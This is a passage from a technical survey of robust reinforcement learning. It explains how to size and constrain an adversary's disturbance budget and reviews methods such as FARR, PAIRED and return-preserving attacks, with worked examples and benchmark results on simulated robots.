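Training only against the strongest adversary lowered nominal (undisturbed) return by 32% to 72%. Adding the ordinary objective recovered most of that loss. On HalfCheetah, nominal return rose from 1,412 to 4,997 while attacked return stayed at about 1,080, and on Hopper and Walker2d both returns rose. Attacked return fell only on Ant. On the other three tasks, most of the nominal loss was therefore avoidable, and the strongest-adversary policies were probably far from efficient, since an efficient policy can't gain nominal return without losing worst-case return.

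The milder adversary in the last row looks for the false observation that most changes the policy's choice of action, rather than the one that most lowers its return. Compared with the row above, it mainly improved returns under attack, which nearly tripled on HalfCheetah and more than doubled on Ant. Li and colleagues call the combined method BARPO. Without any attack, its return on Hopper was 20% higher than PPO's, so the PPO policy was again not optimal.

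The experiments don't confirm that a policy can be fully optimal and fully robust at once. Such a policy would lose nothing under attack, but the BARPO policies still lost between about a third and two thirds of their return. Training may not have found the ideal policy, or the assumption that attacks leave the best action unchanged may not hold. The best command to a robot's joints usually varies with their angles, so even a small error in the observed angle could make the best action for that angle slightly different from the best action for the true one.

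The argument also applies only partly to an adversary that pushes. In the route example, once ε is large enough to make the detour the best choice, better training cannot recover the lost nominal return as long as the objective is the pure worst case.

### Robust policies under thousands of attackers

The return without disturbance is easy to measure, but the return under attack gives only an upper limit on the worst case, because a stronger attacker may exist. Two papers by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou from September 2026, again about false observations, address this with a much larger set of attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* tested each method on each task against 2,328 learned attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* used the same number and found that the attackers most harmful to one defence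 were mostly not the most harmful to another. A small set of attackers can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

The table gives four of the methods, with the nominal return first and the lowest return under attack second. SA-Reg penalises a policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. WocaR-RL favours actions with a high estimated worst-case value. RaC-Radial maximises nominal return subject to a limit on how much an attack may lower the return. Advis estimates the return under attack by reweighting ordinary training episodes.

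| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3555 / 1129 | 4903 / 3796 | 6129 / 401 |
| WocaR-RL | 3317 / 596 | 5666 / −89 | 6403 / 185 |
| RaC-Radial | 2617 / 1487 | 5903 / 3728 | 5585 / 4644 |
| Advis | 2600 / 1569 | 4781 / 4111 | 4627 / 2155 |

The trade-off is clear on Hopper, where Advis had the highest attacked return of any method in the two papers, 39% above SA-Reg's, but an undisturbed return 27% below SA-Reg's. It was much more favorable on Walker2d, where RaC-Radial's undisturbed return was 9% lower than SA-Reg's and its attacked return was more than eleven times as high. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial had the highest undisturbed return of all the methods and still had a return of 3,728 under attack, so the other methods gave up undisturbed return that they could have kept.

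These figures compare robust methods with one another and not with an ordinary PPO policy, so they don't show the full loss in nominal return from robust training. The two papers share authors and several rows of results, so they should count as one body of evidence. Some scores also varied widely. For example, SA-Reg's return under attack on Walker2d was 401, with a standard deviation of about 2,100.

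Andam and colleagues also varied the largest drop in return that RaC-Radial allows under attack. On HalfCheetah, with a limit of 20% of the nominal return, the policy scored 4,680 against one family of attackers. With a limit of 10%, which demands more robustness in training, it scored only 888 against the same family.

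## Choosing what the adversary may change, and by how much

How much nominal return a policy loses depends on the adversary's budget, which includes more than a maximum force. The designer also decides what the adversary may disturb, how often it may act in an episode, and how fast the disturbance may change between steps. Most of the experiments described so far limited only the size of each disturbance, which often lets the adversary create conditions much harsher than any the machine will meet.

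### What to disturb, and how hard

Forces are a natural choice if the machine will meet wind, bumps and collisions, but the designer has to decide where they act. Ranges for physical parameters such as mass, friction and joint stiffness are easier to base on evidence, because an engineer can measure the parameters or look up the manufacturer's tolerances. These parameters mostly stay constant during an episode, so an adversary that can change them at every step is unrealistic. Adding errors to the motor commands requires the least knowledge of the machine and suits worn or imprecise motors.

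Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add an error of at most ε to each motor command. They trained Walker2d policies at several values of ε and tested all of them against attackers of strength 0.2. Training with ε between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best. The lower end did better against weak attackers, such as random errors, and the higher end did better against strong ones.

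This result supports training against an adversary at, or slightly above, the strength expected in use. But it comes from one task, and the method gave roughly half the weight to nominal performance, which probably made a large budget less harmful than in pure worst-case training. The test attackers also acted at every step, so the result doesn't apply to machines that rarely meet strong disturbances.

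### Why independent worst cases exaggerate danger

An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. In the sa-rectangular sets described earlier, its choices are also independent across actions. The name refers to the set's shape. If two exposed steps each have a fall probability between 0 and ε, the possible pairs of probabilities fill a square, and the worst case is the corner where both equal ε.

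This independence lets robust value iteration handle one state at a time. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the worst choices for each state always combine into one permitted worst case. Without independence, the problem can become intractable. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the adversary must choose in advance a limited number of states to disturb.

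The corner of the square can be very unlikely. Suppose each of the bridge's three steps has a 5% chance of being as dangerous as its upper limit. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three are that dangerous at once is about 0.01%, yet worst-case training prepares the policy for this case. A rectangular set is a fair description only when a common cause, such as ice on the whole bridge, could make every step dangerous together.

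Rectangular sets also allow conditions that contradict each other. Suppose a route crosses a smooth rock that is dangerous only in rain and a gravel slope that is dangerous only in dry weather. Each causes a fall 30% of the time when it is dangerous. In any real weather only one of them is dangerous, so the agent survives with probability 0.7. The rectangular adversary makes it rain on the rock and keeps the gravel dry, which lowers the probability to 0.49. With the bridge's rewards of 10 and −10, the route is worth 4 in any real weather but −0.2 against this adversary.

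Linking the adversary's choices across states doesn't always make the worst case less pessimistic. In an *r-rectangular* set, a small number of shared factors determine the dynamics in every state, so the adversary can't choose independently in each one. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards don't depend on the next state, every policy still has the same worst-case return as under the corresponding sa-rectangular set. This is because one setting of the factors is worst in every state, so the adversary loses nothing by using it throughout. Linking states therefore helps only if it forces the adversary to do less harm in one state in order to do more in another.

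### Limiting the number of strikes

Limiting the number of strikes creates such a trade-off. Mannor and colleagues let the dynamics depart from their nominal values at most D times, so the adversary must choose where to strike to do the most harm. In the route example at ε = 0.3, the best choice depends on how many exposed steps the adversary can hit, and the worst-case returns are as follows.

| Strikes allowed | Bridge | Detour | Best choice |
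|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | bridge |
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 | bridge |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | detour |
| 3 | −3.14 | 1.2 | detour |

With one strike, the agent survives the bridge with probability 0.7, so the bridge is worth 10 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3 = 4. With three strikes, the probability falls to 0.7³ = 0.343 and the bridge is worth −3.14. The detour has only one exposed step, so extra strikes don't change its value. The best choice therefore depends on the number of strikes, even though the maximum strike size is the same in every row with a strike.

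The NP-hardness result applies when the adversary commits itself in advance. If it can instead decide during the episode, and the agent can see when it has struck, the problem becomes easy again. Mannor and colleagues add the number of strikes left, d, to the state and work backwards from the end of the episode:

v(s, d) = max over a of min { value of a under the nominal dynamics with d strikes left, worst value of a under a strike with d − 1 left }.

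When d = 0, only the nominal value remains. The computing time grows in proportion to D, so the limit costs little.

The test used a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but twenty come at once on randomly chosen rush days. A policy that allowed for about the average number of rushes did better than one that ignored rushes and one that prepared for a rush every day. It came close to the best possible policy, which was given the probability of a rush. The rushes were random rather than adversarial, like most disturbances in real use, so this is fairly direct evidence that limiting how often the adversary can strike can reduce over-caution.

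Grand-Clément points out that the agent needs to know how many strikes have already happened, which is a serious limitation because a robot that sees only its own state may not be able to tell a strike from bad luck. Mannor and colleagues have in mind events that are easy to recognize, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a day with far more customers than normal demand would plausibly produce. Where the count could be wrong, they suggest allowing one or two extra strikes.

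An exact limit also leaves the policy unprotected once the adversary has used its last strike, because the best policy from then on is the ordinary one. If another strike comes in real use, the policy may be doing something reckless. Training with a limit that varies between episodes and that the protagonist can't see would probably reduce this problem, but the simple calculation above would no longer apply.

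Counting strikes makes little sense when small disturbances happen all the time. For that case, Mannor and colleagues limit the total size of the disturbances, so one at half the maximum uses half a strike. In the route example, an adversary with a total of 0.3 could put all of it on one step of the bridge, which makes the bridge worth 4, or put 0.1 on each of three steps, which makes it worth 4.58. The adversary therefore does slightly better by concentrating the disturbance. Against a robot that recovers easily from single shoves, it might do better by spreading the disturbance out.

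Grand-Clément also describes a more general family, the *k-rectangular* sets, in which the adversary's past choices can leave it with at most k different sets of future options. A limit of D strikes is an example with k = D + 1, because the adversary's future options depend only on how many strikes remain, from 0 to D. The algorithm needs up to k copies of each state, so it becomes impractical when k is large.

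### Limiting how fast the disturbance may change

Wind, payload and floor friction usually change slowly. An adversary limited only by size can blow a robot hard to the southeast at one step and hard to the northwest at the next, which is the example that Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) give in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. They therefore limit both the size of the disturbance w and its change from step to step:

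‖wₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. The adversary then needs ten steps to go from a full push one way to a full push the other way. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the limit on change per step has no effect, since no two permitted disturbances differ by more than 2ε.

A rate limit stops the adversary from reversing but not from pushing steadily. In the route example, an adversary that may start at ε = 0.3 can stay there, and the bridge is still worth −3.14. If it must start at zero and can add at most 0.1 per step, the three fall probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which makes the bridge worth 0.08 and the detour 4.4. Both routes are safer, but the agent still takes the detour. A rate limit is therefore suited to ruling out implausible reversals, but preventing implausibly frequent attacks calls for a strike limit.

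In Liang and colleagues' method, GRAD, the agent and the adversary each build up a collection of policies, and each new policy trains against a mixture of the opponent's. The adversaries disturbed observations, actions or both. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with many joints, GRAD scored 40% more than the other robust methods under rate-limited attacks on its actions, and 17% more when the attacks had no rate limit.

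GRAD was also tested on three robots with altered physics. With stiffer leg joints, its Hopper policy scored 2,692, while the better of two versions of an earlier method designed for modelling errors scored 2,359. Without the change, GRAD scored 3,482 and the earlier method 3,502, so the extra robustness came with almost no loss in normal performance. On HalfCheetah, a tighter limit on one motor cut GRAD's score from 6,047 to 1,369, which was still higher than the score of either version of the earlier method.

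It's hard to say how much of this comes from the rate limit, because GRAD also uses a different training method from its baselines. It trained for 10 to 20 million steps, while the baselines that alternate between training the policy and the adversary had 2 to 10 million. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* applies a similar limit to the physical parameters, which is closer to having an adversary that alters the dynamics. Its policies did better than those from earlier robust methods when conditions changed slowly, and they remained robust in the usual tests.

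A rate limit can also make a learned adversary stronger. When Liang and colleagues attacked the observations of a WocaR-RL policy with different rate limits, the attackers did the most damage at a limit of about 0.02 and less as the limit was loosened. A perfect attacker would do at least as much damage under a looser limit, so the attackers with looser limits must have failed to find the best attack. This may be because a narrower range is easier to search, or because a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes. A designer who adds a rate limit to make training gentler should check that it does.

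### Calibrating the budget to evidence

The strike limit is probably the easiest to calibrate, because it needs only an estimate of how often disturbances occur. Suppose that a strike happens at each step independently, and that A is the expected number of strikes in an episode. Mannor and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of strikes is no more than

A + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18A/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

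In the earlier case, one exposed step in twenty had a 40% chance of causing a fall and the rest were safe. An adversary that could strike at every step with ε = 0.40 made the agent stay put, although the bridge's true expected return was 8.82. The bridge has three exposed steps, so A = 0.15. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives 2.53, which rounds down to a budget of two strikes. The worst-case return is then 20 × 0.6² − 10 = −2.80 for the bridge and −0.40 for the detour, so the agent still stays put.

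The formula gives an upper bound, but with so few steps we can calculate the exact probabilities. The chance of no strike is 0.95³ = 0.857 and the chance of exactly one is 0.135. A budget of one strike therefore covers 99.3% of crossings. With that budget the bridge is worth 10 − 20 × 0.40 = 2, so the agent crosses. Using the formula's looser bound would have reduced average return by 8.82 points for no useful protection.

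The bound is tighter over longer episodes. With 200 steps and a 1% chance of a strike at each, A is 2 and the formula gives a budget of six. The exact answer is five, which covers 98.4% of episodes. An adversary without a limit could strike 200 times. Both calculations assume that strikes are independent. Wind gusts come in clusters, so for them the designer would do better to count the gusts in each recorded episode and set the budget at a high percentile of those counts.

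Test data can also set the size of the disturbance. After n trials of an exposed step without a fall, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of falling is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The agent in the route example takes the bridge when ε is below 0.1056. If all the exposed steps are equally dangerous, 27 trials without a fall are just enough to justify the bridge, even against an adversary that strikes at every step, because they lower the limit to 0.105. With 26 trials the limit is 0.109 and the agent takes the detour.

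How the designer builds the set from the data matters as much as the amount of data. Suppose the three steps of the bridge may differ, and the agent has crossed the whole bridge 27 times without falling. To be 95% sure of all three limits together, the designer can use a 98.3% upper limit on the chance of falling at each step, which is 0.141. The bridge's worst-case return is then 2.69. But the return depends only on the chance of falling somewhere on the bridge, and from the same 27 crossings the designer can be 95% confident that this chance is at most 0.105, which raises the worst-case return to 7.90. If the detour has also had 27 trials without a fall, its worst-case return is 4.32, so the agent takes the detour under the first method and the bridge under the second.

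Petrik and Russel made a general version of this argument in 2019. An uncertainty set only has to give a worst-case return that the true return will exceed with high probability. A set that does this can often be smaller than one that has to contain the true dynamics with high probability. They choose the set by Bayesian inference, which also lets the designer use existing knowledge of the machine.

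The economists Hansen and Sargent calibrate the adversary's strength using the *detection-error probability*, the chance that a statistical test on the available data would confuse the nominal model with the worst-case one. If that chance is tiny, the data have practically ruled out the worst case and the adversary is too strong.

Suppose a robot has logged 100 independent estimates of the sideways force on its body, with a standard deviation of 5 N. If a push and no push are equally likely beforehand, the best test would miss a constant push of size w with probability Φ(−w√100 / (2 × 5)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 10% at w ≈ 1.3 N, so a designer who accepts that error rate would limit a constant push to 1.3 N. This reasoning works only for disturbances that would have been present while the robot was collecting data, so it can't set a limit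 for a collision that has never happened.

The robot's motors also limit how strong the adversary should be. Suppose a robot holds its hand half a metre from a shoulder motor that can produce 40 newton-metres of torque, and holding up the arm takes 25. The remaining 15 can resist a downward force of 30 N at the hand. No policy can hold that pose against 50 N, so an adversary allowed to push that hard all the time can only teach the robot to avoid the pose. This calculation gives only an upper limit for the budget, because it doesn't account for the forces the robot will meet in use.

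### Budgets that depend on the state

If the same robot bends its arm so that the hand is a quarter of a metre from the shoulder, the spare torque can resist at least 60 N. With a fixed limit of 50 N, the robot can therefore withstand the strongest push in only one of the two poses. For the same reason, Schott and colleagues let the adversary choose the direction of a disturbance separately from its size, and set the size according to the state. A disturbance can then be strong where the agent can easily recover and weak on their narrow bridge.

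Control theory offers a way to do this for stability. In the earlier one-number system, x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, an unrestrained adversary made training unstable. With the protagonist at its equilibrium policy, K ≈ −5.50, the system becomes x′ = 0.225x − 0.15w. If the adversary's push is limited to at most ρ times the distance from the target, so that |w| ≤ ρ|x|, the worst push multiplies that distance by 0.225 + 0.15ρ at each step, and the system stays stable as long as ρ is below about 5.2.

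For the weaker starting controller, K = −4.6, the limit is about 2.5, so an adversary with ρ = 3 would destabilise it but not the equilibrium controller. The right budget therefore depends on how good the protagonist is as well as on the state.

A *dissipation inequality* expresses the same idea for more complicated systems. It treats a quantity such as x² as energy stored in the system and requires that the energy grow only when the disturbance supplies enough of it. For the equilibrium controller above,

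x′² − x² ≤ 0.045w² − 0.899x².

The left side is the change in stored energy. The first term on the right is the most energy the push can supply, and the second is the energy the controller removes. The stored energy can't grow unless |w| is more than about 4.5 times |x|, which is slightly stricter than the exact limit of 5.2. Zhai and colleagues adapted this kind of inequality from H-infinity control and used it to constrain both players, so that the system stays stable during training.

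A purely proportional limit allows no push at x = 0, so a robot that is standing still would never practise the first moment of being knocked off balance. Adding a small fixed allowance to the proportional one would fix this.

### Signs that the budget is wrong

When the adversary's budget is too small, the policy behaves almost exactly like one trained without an adversary. It does well in the undisturbed simulator and against its own training adversary, but fails when the disturbance is slightly stronger, more frequent or of a different kind. Good results against the training adversary are therefore no evidence that the budget was large enough.

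When the adversary's budget is too large, nominal return falls sharply and performance under strong attack improves little or even gets worse. Nie and colleagues found both a reasonable trade-off and a very bad one when they compared TD3, an ordinary training method, with two older methods that train the protagonist alongside an adversary that corrupts its actions. The table gives the return without disturbance, then the return under the strongest attack. For the adversarial methods, it gives the better of the two scores.

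| Task | TD3 | Trained with an action adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2865 / 806 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 2616 / 1070 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 1461 / 676 |
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 705 / 56 |

On Hopper, the adversarial policies lost 9% of their undisturbed return and scored 30% more under attack. On Walker2d, they lost about a third and scored 45% more under attack, which might be worthwhile for a machine that is likely to be attacked. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they lost around 85% of their undisturbed return and also did much worse under attack.

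Nie and colleagues did not vary the strength of these older adversaries, so the scores in the last two rows could be due to either poor training or too large a budget. A designer with such scores can retrain with smaller budgets. If nominal return recovers only when the budget is so small that the policy fails under realistic disturbances, the budget's size is probably not the problem, and the designer should check how often the adversary strikes or how fast it can change direction.

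## Keeping the adversary from setting unsolvable tasks

Retraining with smaller budgets works when the budget is a single number. If the adversary has dozens of settings, each needs its own limit, and some permitted combinations may still be impossible to solve. A designer can instead give the adversary a wide choice of settings and add a rule based on whether the task can be solved. Lanier and colleagues penalise the adversary for any task on which no policy could do well enough. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, reward it only when another policy would have done better than the one being trained. Schott and colleagues weaken each disturbance until the agent can earn a set share of the return.

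### A penalty for infeasible tasks

A *task* θ is one complete setting of whatever the adversary controls, such as the position of every obstacle or the distribution of wind forces in an episode. Write J(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on that task. Lanier and colleagues call a task *λ-feasible* if some policy can earn at least λ on it:

max over π of J(π, θ) ≥ λ.

The FARR method leaves the game unchanged on feasible tasks. On an infeasible task, it replaces the protagonist's return with a large constant C. Because the adversary is trained to minimize the protagonist's return, C penalizes it for choosing infeasible tasks.

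If C is higher than any return the protagonist can earn, every feasible task is better for the adversary than every infeasible one. Lanier and colleagues prove that the adversary then never uses an infeasible task at equilibrium, if at least one feasible task exists. The solution is also a solution of the game with the infeasible tasks removed, but the designer doesn't need to know which tasks those are.

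In the game with three cabinets, Lanier and colleagues set λ = 1 and C = 500. The other payoffs in this table are illustrative.

| Protagonist's choice | Left | Middle | Right (locked) | Right (locked), under FARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grab the bowl | 2 | 1 | −2 | 500 |
| Don't try | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

In the original game, the threat of the locked cabinet keeps the protagonist from trying, so it earns 0. The best possible return with the locked cabinet is 0, which is below λ, so FARR penalizes the adversary for choosing it. The adversary's best choice is now the middle cabinet, and the protagonist tries and earns 1.

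The threshold λ has to be higher than the return for doing nothing. At λ = 0, the locked cabinet would count as feasible, because the protagonist can get a return of 0 there by doing nothing. The adversary would not be penalized for setting that task, and the protagonist would do nothing, as before.

### Finding the feasible tasks during training

FARR has to determine which tasks are feasible while it trains the protagonist. It uses policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds up a collection of protagonist policies and a collection of tasks.

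1. Estimate the return of every stored policy on every stored task, and replace it with C where the task is infeasible.
2. Treat these numbers as a matrix game and solve it. The solution gives a mixture of policies for the protagonist and a mixture of tasks for the adversary.
3. Train a new protagonist policy on the adversary's mixture and store it.
4. Draw three new tasks at random. For each one, train a separate *evaluator* policy on that task alone, and count the task as feasible if the evaluator reaches λ. Store the tasks.
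5. Go back to step 1.

The result is a mixture of policies, from which the protagonist draws one at the start of each episode.

Lanier and colleagues first tested FARR in Lava World, a 5 × 5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary places a goal that the protagonist can't see. The protagonist loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, for at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15, even if the goal is there. At λ = −10, a goal in the lava counts as infeasible and any other goal counts as feasible.

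An ordinary worst-case adversary always put the goal in the lava. The protagonist then lost 20 points for a fruitless search but only 15 for jumping into the lava immediately, so it learned to jump. Domain randomisation, which trains on tasks drawn uniformly at random, led to the same behavior because most possible goals were in the lava. FARR produced the highest worst-case return over the feasible goals.

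FARR's success depended on the solver as well as the penalty. When Lanier and colleagues trained all the players together continuously instead of using PSRO, FARR failed to converge, and its worst-case return over feasible goals never rose above −9. A good solution requires the adversary to randomise over many hidden goals, but the players kept cycling between nearly deterministic strategies.

They also ran tests on three simulated robots. The adversary chose the two parameters of a probability distribution, from which the simulator drew a horizontal force on the robot's torso at every step. Some of these distributions made it almost impossible to earn reward. To find out which were feasible, the researchers trained seven policies on each of 121 parameter settings and averaged their returns. They then scored every method by its lowest return on any feasible setting.

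| Robot | Thresholds λ | Where another method also did well |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −1000, 0, 1000 | Regret, at 1000 |
| Hopper | 200, 400, 600 | Regret and domain randomisation, at 600 |
| Walker2d | 200, 400, 600 | None |

FARR did well at all nine combinations of robot and threshold, while ordinary worst-case training consistently failed to learn. The other methods did well only at the highest thresholds, probably because a high threshold λ leaves only fairly mild forces in the feasible set. FARR's adversary used some forces well inside the feasible set and some at its edge. The ordinary adversary chose forces too strong to be feasible at any of the thresholds.

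The test favours FARR because it scores each method on the feasible set for a given λ, and only FARR uses λ in training. The results are good evidence that impossible tasks ruin worst-case training and that the penalty prevents this. But the experiments don't compare FARR with an adversary whose force range a designer has tuned by hand, a realistic alternative when there are only two parameters.

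### Rewarding the adversary for regret

The *regret* of a policy on a task is the difference between the return that the best policy for the task would earn and the return the policy actually earns:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ).

Dennis and colleagues train the adversary to maximise this difference, the regret, instead of minimising the protagonist's return. If a maze has no path to its goal, every policy fails equally, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by building it. The designer doesn't need to set a threshold.

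The best policy is unknown, so the PAIRED method trains another agent, the *antagonist*, to stand in for it. The adversary builds an environment, and the protagonist and antagonist each play several episodes in it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. As the protagonist learns to solve easy tasks, the adversary has to find harder ones to keep earning reward, so difficulty tends to rise during training.

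Dennis and colleagues show how this differs from worst-case training with two policies and two tasks.

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Worst-case training chooses policy A, which never succeeds, because A avoids losing a single point on an unsolvable task. Minimising the largest regret chooses policy B. A more general theorem covers problems in which every return counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the two groups is wider than the range within either. If some policy succeeds on every solvable task, minimising the largest regret will choose a policy that does so.

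In the PAIRED maze experiments, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. On a hand-designed labyrinth that the agents had never seen, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, agents trained against a worst-case adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random layouts in none. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials and the other two groups never did.

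An experiment on Hopper is closer to the problem of disturbing forces. The adversary added torques to the robot's joints. These were limited at first to a tenth of the robot's own strength, and after 300 rounds the limit equaled the robot's full strength. At that limit, the worst-case adversary drove the protagonist's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable, and PAIRED's protagonist coped better with changes in mass and friction. This shows that regret can restrain an adversary that is far too strong. The experiment didn't test whether regret works better than a sensible force limit, because the worst-case adversary didn't have one.

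### Where regret falls short

An unsolvable task has zero regret only if every policy does equally badly on it. When the goal in Lava World is in the lava, a protagonist that keeps searching earns −20 and one that jumps into the lava earns −15, so the searcher's regret is 5. This probably explains why the regret adversary in Lanier and colleagues' experiment still placed some goals, though not most, in the lava. The protagonist trained against it had a lower worst-case return over feasible goals than FARR's.

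The same happens in the route example. If a fall is certain at every exposed step, no policy can cross, but an agent that tries earns −10 and one that stays put earns 0. The adversary therefore gets a regret of 10 from an impossible crossing.

Even when every task is solvable, minimising regret can produce a policy that does poorly in the worst case. Suppose the adversary chooses a single chance of falling, e, between 0 and 0.25, for all exposed steps. The detour earns at least 2 for every e, so the best policy does too.

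| Choice | Regret at e = 0 | Regret at e = 0.25 | Largest regret | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 3.56 | 3.56 | −1.56 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Staying put | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that has to commit to one route minimises its largest regret by taking the bridge, although the detour guarantees a return of 2. Choosing at random between the two routes would lower the largest regret to about 1.9, but the worst-case return would be only about 0.1. Regret counts missing out on 10 points on a safe day the same as losing 10 points on a dangerous one. If a fall would destroy the robot, the designer needs to consider the worst-case return as well as regret.

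PAIRED can overestimate regret when outcomes are random, because it compares the antagonist's best return over several episodes with the protagonist's average return. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both always take the detour, with a 50% chance of falling. Both average −2, but the antagonist's best return will usually be 6. The estimated regret is then about 8, so the adversary can earn reward by making outcomes more random.

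An adversary that starts by building impossible tasks may never learn to build possible ones. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that filled in the maze cell by cell. The paths that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual design. They suspect that the untrained adversary built mostly impossible mazes, where regret is zero, so it had nothing to learn from. They therefore advise checking that an adversary acting at random sometimes produces solvable environments.

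### Preserving part of the return at every state

FARR and PAIRED judge a task as a whole, whereas Schott and colleagues apply their rule to every state and action. Let Q₀(s, a) be the highest return the agent can still earn after taking action a in state s when there is no adversary, and let Q_ε(s, a) be the highest it can earn against the strongest permitted adversary. An attack *preserves* a fraction f of the return if, for every state and action,

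Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_ε(s, a) + f · [Q₀(s, a) − Q_ε(s, a)].

Q_attack is the highest return available to a policy that has adapted to the attack. At f = 0 the adversary may use its full budget, and at f = 1 it may do no harm. (Schott and colleagues write f as α.)

In the route example with a budget of ε = 0.40, the rule at f = 0.6 gives these limits. The agent can't turn back once it starts to cross.

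| Exposed step | Q₀ | Q_ε | Lowest permitted value | Permitted chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, first step | 10 | −5.68 | 3.73 | 0.077 |
| Bridge, second step | 10 | −2.80 | 4.88 | 0.114 |
| Bridge, last step | 10 | 2.00 | 6.80 | 0.160 |
| Detour | 6 | −0.40 | 3.44 | 0.160 |

The adversary has to be weakest at the start of the bridge, when the agent still has two more exposed steps to survive, so the rule limits how harm compounds over an episode. The bridge is now worth 3.73 and the detour 3.44, so the agent takes the bridge, although it would stay put against an adversary with the full budget. At f = 0.3, the bridge is worth −0.98 and the detour 1.52, so the agent takes the detour.

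An agent that maximises a weighted sum of nominal and worst-case return, with weight f on the nominal part, would make the same choices. It switches to a safer action when the improvement in the worst case is more than f/(1 − f) times the loss in nominal return. At f = 0.6 that factor is 1.5. The detour improves the worst case by 5.28 and lowers nominal return by 4, so the agent doesn't take it, because the improvement would have to exceed 6. Schott and colleagues derive a general version of this result, which is only approximate because in many problems no attack can bring every state and action exactly to its lowest permitted value.

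The adversary's budget still matters. Schott and colleagues prove that if the adversary is so strong that every action has the same worst-case value, the rule ranks actions as they would be ranked without an adversary. This removes the incentive to give up, but also any incentive to prefer a safer route. The policy can still learn to recover from disturbances along its usual path. To learn which routes are safer, it needs worst-case values that differ between actions by about as much as the nominal values do.

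Schott and colleagues illustrate the rule on a small grid with a goal worth 1 and fatal cells worth −1. The adversary alters the agent's movements, within a fairly large budget. Robust value iteration produces a policy that avoids the path to the goal, while a version that preserves 30% of the return reaches the goal. Their algorithm shrinks the disturbance allowed for each state and action wherever the value falls too low. The algorithm may find only a local optimum, and the example covers only one grid.

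### Choosing the size of an attack with a learned critic

For a robot with continuous states, nobody can compute these values exactly. Schott and colleagues use an existing attack method to choose the direction of the disturbance, and train a critic to choose its size. The critic is a neural network that takes the state, the action and a candidate size, and predicts the return for a *reference policy*, a copy of the protagonist that changes more slowly. Another network predicts the return under constant attacks. Its predictions for no attack and for a full-strength attack give the two ends of the gap.

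At each step, the method checks 40 candidate sizes and finds the largest that keeps the predicted return above the permitted minimum. It then draws a size at random, with a 99% chance of staying below that limit, so that the critic trains on a range of sizes. The average size drawn is only about a fifth of the limit, so training with an f of 0.6 is milder than the definition of f suggests.

The experiments used only observation attacks on a single robot. Schott and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million with them. Policies trained with f between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over the whole range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best.

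Policies trained against attacks of one constant size did well mainly at that size. Training with sizes drawn uniformly at random gave broader robustness, but in the main comparison the policy with f = 0.6 scored higher at every attack size and without an attack. In tests with other kinds of attack, baselines tuned to a particular size sometimes did slightly better at that size, but worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

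These results support adapting the size of an attack to the state, but they are preliminary. They come from a preprint with three random starts per setting. The researchers also searched over three settings for their method and only one for the random-size baseline, which may have favored their method. They did not test attacks on the dynamics, so it is still unknown how well the learned critic would limit an adversary that pushes a robot.

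### What the designer still has to set

With FARR, the designer chooses λ instead of a force limit. In the route example, suppose the adversary can set any chance of falling from 0 to 1, the same at every exposed step. At λ = 2, the hardest feasible task has a 25% chance of falling, and the protagonist takes the detour, as it would with a budget of ε = 0.25. At λ = 4.5, the hardest feasible task has about a 10% chance of falling, and the protagonist takes the bridge. At λ = 0, every task is feasible because staying put earns 0, and the protagonist gives up. So each positive λ corresponds to some ε, and a poor choice of λ does the same harm as a poor choice of budget.

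A threshold is still useful if the designer knows what return to require. Lanier and colleagues recommend setting it to the lowest average return that an optimal agent would earn in any of the conditions expected in use. If that figure is unknown and the adversary has only a few settings, they suggest tuning the adversary's limits directly. If the adversary has many settings, searching for a single λ may be easier than searching for dozens of ranges.

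But FARR is also least tested on high-dimensional problems. Its adversary controlled the position of one goal in Lava World and two numbers in the robot experiments. FARR draws new tasks at random, so it would rarely find the hardest feasible task when dozens of settings interact. Lanier and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method.

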